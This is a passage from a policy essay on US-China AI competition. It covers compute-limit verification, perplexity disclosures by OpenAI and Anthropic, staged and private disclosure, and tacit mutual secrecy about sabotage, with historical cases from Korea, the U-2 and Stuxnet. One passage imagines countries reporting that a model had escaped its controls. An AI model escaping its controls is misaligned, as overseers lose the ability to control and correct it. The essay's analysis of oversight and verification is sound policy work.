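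One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that would make military AI easier to recognise. The cartel could require armed forces to use separate networks and distinctive hardware, or to add markers that civilian systems lack. The proposed precedent is the way long-range missiles became distinguishable from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s, they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground, so an observer could tell them apart.

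This would make AI-equipped weapons easier to count. It would help less with intelligence recursion, because the most worrying system might be a research model with no military label in an ordinary company data centre. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible and that no major power will be far ahead for long. Both assumptions are less likely to hold if companies keep their best models internal for many months.

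The description of the dead zone may be too pessimistic about simple limits. Inspectors may need to see a model's algorithms and data to check how it works, but they may not need to see them to check how much computation went into it.

### Checking a limit without seeing the model

Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than a certain amount of computation. A method that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 would work roughly like this:

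1. During training, the chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any weight changes but does not reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run and declares how much computation it used.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints on them belong to a declared run.
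4. The inspectors choose random segments of the run, and the developer repeats them on a computer that both countries trust. The inspectors learn only whether the results match the fingerprints.

The inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the work. If the developer had falsified 2% of the segments, checking 150 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, 150 is 1.5% of the total.

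The weights and training data would never leave the developer's control, but both countries would have to trust the equipment. The inspectors might suspect that the developer had tampered with the chips, and the developer might suspect that the shared computer was secretly copying its data. A limit on computation also wouldn't stop a developer from finding a better method that produces a much stronger model with the same number of chips.

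The technology for verifying what AI systems can do is not ready. Patell and Guest call it "relatively nascent", drawing on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. The review describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, which use security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Some of the devices had not yet been built or tested against a determined cheat. The designers of another kind of chip-based control wrote in 2025 that it might still need "several years" of development. Whistleblower protection needs no new hardware, so governments could start there, though China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a scheme in the other country that they could not observe.

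### Proving that nothing is hidden

Even if a rival could check every declared project perfectly, the leader might still have secret ones. To rule out a secret data centre, the rival would have to account for nearly all the leader's chips. Epoch AI counts about 20 million AI chips worldwide, so a 1% error would leave 200,000 unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would also need to look inside known data centres, where a secret project would be easiest to run.

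But the rival may not need complete proof. Inspections that track chips and large sites could lower its fears enough to prevent an attack if dangerous AI needed far more computing power than a hidden site could hold. They would reassure it much less if better methods made a small site sufficient. Supporters of MAIM, who also want inspections, face the same problem.

### Two strategies that need less trust

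Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", is meant to make peace depend less on either side's promises. Besides promising not to attack each other's AI, the United States and China would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in how it used new AI capabilities, so that other countries would not expect it to subjugate them.

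Mazarr admits there is too little trust for such promises to be enough. He would also have the United States watch China's progress, keep up with it, and protect American society as a whole, with stronger cybersecurity and with power and water systems that can keep working after an attack. He considers this protection the most important part, because he expects AI to bring a series of separate dangers, many from criminals or terrorists, before it gives any country dominance.

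Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy has much in common with Mazarr's approach and also takes the Cold War as a model. But Mazarr begins with promises and openness about American policy, whereas Frelinger and Mueller emphasize resilience and countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They want American leaders to keep as many options as possible, however the race turns out.

The Rideout strategy depends less on China's promises, so it would be safer if China broke them, but it may be worse at reassuring China. A defence against AI-enabled weapons could protect American cities, but if it could also stop Chinese nuclear missiles, Beijing might see it as part of a plan for dominance. Mazarr's strategy would be weaker if AI gave one country a sudden, lasting advantage, because the other would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.

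The two strategies call for different disclosures. Mazarr's depends on each country following the other's progress closely, so shared test results would help it more. Frelinger and Mueller's depends mainly on a rival believing that an attack would fail. The United States could show that its data centres had backups without showing how good its models were.

Mueller adds, in his chapter of the earlier collection, that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Shared access to useful AI services would fit this better than a single gift of technology. He also suggests that a joint AI project by the United States and its allies might reassure Beijing even if it excluded China, provided Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington.

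### A shared measure of progress

In November 2026 the American company OpenAI revealed something about its pace without explaining its methods. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

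A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2, and lower values of both are better.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own computer code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The chart also included an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of the calculation. Outsiders could therefore see a sharp change of pace that data-centre images would not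 have shown.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. A model would take about seven weeks to cross that range at the new pace, compared with 11 months at the old one, so developers would have to publish figures often for anyone to notice in time.

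Perplexity figures from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its log perplexity is 1.39. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its log perplexity is 0.69, because the measure is averaged over tokens, although its prediction is no better. Companies could avoid this by measuring per character, but they would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code with competitors, so an outside body might have to keep a secret text and run the tests.

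Anthropic replied by publishing its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its models much more capable, and the limit would encourage it to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thought companies could easily manipulate the measure.

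The exchange suggests that a measure can be useful for disclosure even if it makes a poor limit. Two competing companies published figures they normally keep secret, without having to reveal their training methods. But a rival state would still have to trust those figures. An outside examiner could check the figure for a particular model by supplying new text, but could not show that the company had no better model. The figures also don't show how the American government would use the technology, and the sevenfold acceleration might alarm a nervous rival.

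On 30 November, four days before Anthropic's reply, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for an agreement to accompany the numbers. They want AI companies to agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such an agreement would be better evidence of the companies' intentions than a curve is. But without a penalty, a company that broke it would lose little except its reputation.

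A rival watching for intelligence recursion would learn more from the share of AI research that AI itself performs than from perplexity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers this share, as well as how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such figures.

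Governments could start by sharing information about accidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His office says it would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, as well as independent checks. Countries could report that a model had escaped its controls without saying how they had trained it. Such reports would reveal little about who was ahead, but they would give rivals evidence of dangers they share. Abraham and colleagues' model suggests that this evidence could make rivals more willing to slow down.

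### Private briefings and staged disclosure

A leader can show its evidence to a rival privately. If American officials briefed their Chinese counterparts in private, other countries and companies would learn less than they would from a public demonstration. It would also spare Chinese leaders the embarrassment of a public display of American superiority, which might push them to respond.

Private meetings are better for sharing facts than for making promises. In a briefing, a leader can offer evidence that its rival can check, such as a model's answer to a problem the rival has just set. But a leader can make or break a private promise with little consequence, and Patell and Guest treat such promises as a standard example of "cheap talk". To make its promise credible, the leader would have to make it publicly or back it with something it could lose. Regular private meetings would still help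 the leader find out whether its rival believed the promise, in time to offer more if it didn't.

A state could also let an intermediary see the evidence first. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked this way, and METR was free to say whether its findings depended on material Anthropic had removed. China would probably not accept an American organisation in this role, so the two governments would need an organisation they both trusted, or a team with members from each country.

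Full access might not reassure a rival. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain. Chinese experts who saw the same evidence might choose the most worrying interpretation.

Two rivals that do not trust each other could exchange information in small steps. Suppose that if they exchanged everything at once, either could gain 30 points by learning the other's secrets and revealing none of its own. If they divided the exchange into ten equal steps and stopped as soon as one side failed to reveal its share, a cheater would gain only 3 points and lose the benefits of the remaining steps. They might begin by disclosing the number of chips at a few sites, then jointly test released models, and only later discuss models in internal use.

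This would take time, and a leader with a six-month advantage may not have much. It could save some by offering talks along with its first disclosure, as Bohr wanted Roosevelt to do in 1944, before the United States had a finished weapon.

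## Can rivals keep quiet about each other's secrets to avoid escalation?

Rivals have sometimes kept a conflict small by telling the public less. If one state detects another's hostile act and does not publicise it, both may escape pressure to escalate. States can maintain this tacit mutual secrecy without agreeing to it or even discussing it. If it worked for AI, the United States and China could spy on and sabotage each other's projects without escalating to war.

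### Why a state would keep its rival's secret

The political scientist Austin Carson developed the main theory of this behaviour in a 2015 article on the Korean War, *Facing Off and Saving Face*, and a 2018 book, *Secret Wars*. In his account, when a state secretly joins a foreign war, a rival power usually finds out and could embarrass it by publishing the evidence. Often the rival stays silent instead, and it may even help hide the intervention.

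Carson thinks both states are trying to avoid escalation. Once a hostile act is public, voters and politicians may demand retaliation that their government does not want. Each side may also wrongly conclude that the other wants a bigger war. A state that hides its intervention shows that it cares enough to act but wants to stay within limits, and a rival that keeps quiet shows similar restraint. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre, and describes the rivals as fighting "backstage", where they can see each other but the audience cannot see them.

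Suppose a war would do a government 100 units of harm, and exposing its rival's act would bring it 10 units of benefit in sympathy and support. If exposure raised the chance of war from 5% to 25%, the expected harm would rise by 20 units, so the government would keep quiet. If the benefit were 30 units instead, the government would publish.

Governments often keep denying an operation after newspapers have reported it. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Carson's book, stresses this difference between knowing something and acknowledging it. In Carson's view, even an unconvincing denial can help limit a war, because it shows the rival that the intervener does not want an open confrontation.

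### Soviet pilots over Korea

Soviet pilots attacked American aircraft near the Yalu River, on North Korea's border with China, on 1 November 1950, according to The Washington Times (2003). Stalin had sent them to protect Chinese forces entering the Korean War, but he did not want a war with the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), the pilots disguised themselves by wearing North Korean uniforms and flying planes with North Korean markings from bases in China. They were supposed to speak Korean on the radio, so they carried a list of phrases written in Russian letters. Their commanders kept them away from the Yellow Sea and from territory held by the American-led United Nations (UN) forces, where the enemy might capture them. One pilot who came down in UN territory in May 1951 shot himself.

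The Americans soon saw through the disguise because they heard Russian on the radio and knew that China had no trained fighter pilots, as historian Kathryn Weathersby explains in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the war. The U.S. State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, a top-secret intelligence estimate from 1952, found signs of "a de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union.

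In the same estimate, American analysts were almost certain that the Soviets believed they could send more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria without serious risk of a wider war. The analysts doubted that Moscow thought it could fly over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. Both governments therefore seem to have understood where the limit was, though neither had announced it.

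President Truman kept the Soviet role secret because he feared a public outcry for war against the Soviet Union, according to Weathersby. Lineer's US Army thesis, *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (1993), suggests that Truman could have published the evidence, done nothing or actively concealed it. Lineer reconstructed these options himself, but he draws on declassified papers to argue that the State Department coordinated a government-wide policy of concealment.

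President Eisenhower continued the policy after the fighting ended in July 1953. That December, the American delegate told the UN that Soviet officers had run prison camps in which prisoners were killed, but did not mention Soviet combat forces. Officials had agreed on a figure of up to 20,000 Soviet troops in Korea in the summer of 1951, and an internal memorandum shows that they were holding it back for a rebuttal. By then they were keeping the secret partly to use if the argument went badly.

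Individual Americans had to keep quiet too. Royce Williams, a US Navy pilot, fought seven Soviet jets in 1952 and was under orders for more than 50 years not to tell anyone, according to Rooney's *Top Secret* (2018). He received the Medal of Honor in February 2026, aged 100 (SOAA's *Secret Dogfight Takes Center Stage*). In 1989, Soviet veterans had begun to describe their part.

Tens of thousands of Soviet personnel took part in the air war over Korea, and many American pilots suspected whom they were fighting. In the later years, Soviet planes often carried Soviet markings. The secret lasted because hardly anyone outside the two governments could prove Soviet involvement to the public. It is harder to show that the secrecy prevented a larger war, because Truman and Stalin both badly wanted to avoid one and might have done so even if the public had known.

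### The U-2 flights

The U-2 was an American spy plane that flew so high that officials hoped Soviet radar would not detect it. Before its first flight over the Soviet Union, Khrushchev had already complained in private about other American intruders. According to the Cold War Museum, he told General Nathan Twining, the visiting head of the US Air Force, in June 1956 that the Soviets would shoot down "uninvited guests".

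The Soviets objected openly when the U-2 flights began on 4 July. Their embassy protested in *Soviet Note No. 23* (1956), and The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that their ambassador told reporters about the protest as he left the secretary of state's office. The note described the plane as a twin-engine bomber, though the U-2 had one engine. According to the CIA's *Soviet Protest Note*, the Soviet note detailed the routes but left out Moscow and Leningrad because the Soviets had failed to track those parts of the flights. The protest therefore gave the Americans useful information about Soviet radar. Eisenhower suspended the flights but later allowed more.

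Soviet leaders said little in public for most of the next four years because, according to the U.S. State Department, they had no definitive proof that the planes were American, and publicity would have drawn attention to their inability to shoot them down. Embarrassment explains this silence better than fear of escalation does.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, which gave them proof of the flights and a success to boast about. American officials claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, until Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot. Khrushchev left Eisenhower room to blame subordinates, but Eisenhower accepted responsibility. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* recounts how their summit in Paris collapsed that month. Khrushchev had known about the flights for years and had still agreed to the summit,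 so the public exposure and Eisenhower's admission seem to have done more damage than the spying.

### Messages and broken rules

A covert act can carry a message to a rival that detects it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that states use such acts to show how determined they are. O'Rourke (2017) lists in *Article Review 76* their three reasons a rival might take the message seriously: the state has spent resources it cannot recover, it has risked a response, and its leaders could face trouble at home if the operation came out. Their evidence comes from Soviet and American operations in Angola and Afghanistan.

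O'Rourke argues that the same three facts can suggest weakness, since a covert operation costs less and carries fewer risks than an open one. She counted 66 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and only six open ones. In most of the covert cases, Washington cared too little about the outcome to send troops. Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that if open action is impractical, the rival will compare the covert act with diplomacy or doing nothing. A rival may still struggle to tell which comparison to make, or whether the act was meant as a message.

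Governments also keep quiet when they catch other states breaking international rules. As Carson and Allison Carnegie discuss in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), publishing evidence of a violation, such as a secret nuclear site, may show the violator how the accuser found it. One remedy is to give the intelligence in confidence to an international body, such as the UN's nuclear agency, which can investigate without revealing the source. In other work, Carson and Carnegie argue that exposure can also weaken a rule by revealing how many states are breaking it.

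### When the silence is likely to last

These cases suggest that mutual secrecy is most likely to last if:

- both governments know about the act, and each can tell that the other knows
- both would rather keep the conflict limited than risk a larger one to win it
- few outsiders can prove what happened
- neither government would gain more from exposure than it would lose

Critics question whether governments will meet these conditions in more serious conflicts. In Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), John Schuessler argues that great powers fight in secret when they can accept losing. He would not expect the theory to apply to an American war with China over Taiwan, where the stakes would be much higher.

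Jessica Weeks doubts that secrecy suits democratic leaders as well as Carson suggests. A president who hides a forceful response may look weak, and if the operation leaks, voters may feel deceived. Carson answers that a president could privately brief hawkish members of Congress on the response.

Dan Reiter adds that large operations are hard to hide. China could not have driven the UN forces out of North Korea with an army small enough to keep secret. Carson's theory fits 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, but Reiter warns that the historical record is patchy because historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out.

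Private investigators have made the third condition harder to meet. Winter-Levy gives the example of Bellingcat, a group of researchers who apparently identified the Russian agents sent to Britain to poison Sergei Skripal, a former spy. British officials reportedly learned of several of its findings only shortly before the public did.

### Stuxnet

Private experts also exposed Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts or their own mistakes at first, so Iran did not yet know there was an attack to keep quiet about.

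In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found the worm while helping a customer in Iran. Specialists elsewhere analyzed the code and published what it did. That November, Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

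Iran did not go to war. American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of attacking American banks between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts regard those attacks as retaliation. Carson's idea of an open secret fits this outcome, since Iran could respond in kind without having to answer an official American admission. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and had little to gain from a war, so the lack of an admission may not have mattered much.

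Research on cyber operations offers other reasons for not claiming responsibility. The political scientists Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argued in 2018 that a state is most likely to claim an attack when it wants to coerce the victim, and will then usually do so privately. Stuxnet, by contrast, could slow Iran's uranium enrichment without Iran knowing who had sent it. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal pointed out in 2021 that accused states often neither confirm nor deny an attack. A state that remains a suspect can look capable without openly admitting to the attack, which might provoke retaliation.

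Governments sometimes expose their rivals' hacking. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues, but the dispute did not become violent. Exposure may therefore be less dangerous than Carson's wartime cases suggest, at least when the hostile act is theft.

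### Would rivals keep quiet about AI sabotage?

Any answer is extrapolation, because no public evidence establishes that one government has sabotaged another's frontier AI project, let alone that both then kept quiet about it.

Private companies would make silence difficult. An American AI company would probably notice an attack before its government did, and might publicise it to warn customers or explain a delay. In November 2025 Anthropic publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must generally disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, though the attorney general can delay this on national security grounds. Employees also leak secrets. If five organisations knew about an attack and each had an independent 20% chance of revealing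 it within a year, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 67%. Beijing could silence a Chinese company more easily than Washington could silence an American one, but it could not silence the foreign security firms that might find the same malicious code.

The two governments might also disagree about whether an attack had happened. Suppose a company has 20 serious training failures in a year, and a rival caused one of them. Without other evidence, its engineers would give each failure only a 5% chance of being sabotage. If they missed the attack, the attacker might mistake their silence for restraint, or strike harder to make sure they noticed.

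The opposite mistake, blaming China for an accident, could be worse. If Washington retaliated in secret, China could not deny an accusation it had never heard, and Chinese officials would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. A public accusation creates pressure to escalate, but it also gives an innocent government a chance to answer.

Silence can hide a lead as well as an attack. If an American company postponed a model without explanation, a foreign government could not tell whether sabotage had delayed the company or its staff were using the model to build a better one. Even the saboteur might not know how much damage it had done. Sabotage that set the leader back six months should reassure a nervous rival, but not if the leader hid the damage.

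Whether both governments would prefer a limited conflict depends on what they think AI can do. If China regards AI mainly as a useful technology for its economy, it can accept losing some rounds of a covert contest, as the Soviet Union could in Korea. If either government thinks superintelligence will decide whether it survives, Schuessler's objection applies, and that government might expose its rival's programme to win over allies or raise money for its own. But a president who feared that news of a Chinese AGI programme would speed up the race, as it seemed to in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, would have a reason to keep the news from the public.

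Mutual secrecy therefore seems more plausible for spying and minor sabotage than for a serious attempt to stop a project. Only the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder could stay hidden, since a missile strike on a data centre would be visible to neighbours and on satellite images. Even a covert cyberattack would probably stay secret for months, not for decades as the Soviet role in the Korean air war did.

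### Can a threat deter if only governments know about it?

Mutual secrecy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on the leading state expecting sabotage if it bids for dominance. If China sabotaged an American training run and both governments hid it, most company directors, investors and members of Congress would go on planning as if no one would interfere.

The governments could share the knowledge with each other and keep it from the public, since deterrence requires only that decision-makers know about the threat. After an attack, China could tell Washington privately which work had provoked it. If American investigators recognised half of the attacks and correctly guessed the reason for half of those, Washington would understand the message behind only a quarter of all attacks. Private admissions would raise that share to nearly all.

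The president would then have to get the message to the companies, because their executives decide which models to train. Briefing them would add people who might leak. Ordering them to stop without explaining why would probably lead to lawsuits and questions from reporters. China would also take a risk, since Washington could publish the admission. A spoken message through an intelligence service would be easier to disown than a written one, but American officials might give it less weight.

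Private understandings may also be harder to reach over AI than they were in the Korean War. Soviet and American pilots fought each other for more than two years, and both governments could see on a map which territory was out of bounds. AI research has no such border, and a rival might have only one or two chances to show what it would not tolerate before a leader's intelligence recursion had gone too far to stop.

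Each government could instead say openly which kinds of AI research it considered intolerable, but deal with individual acts of sabotage in private. Companies would know which research was off limits, and neither government would face public demands to avenge a particular attack. But executives who never heard about the sabotage might conclude that nobody was enforcing these limits.
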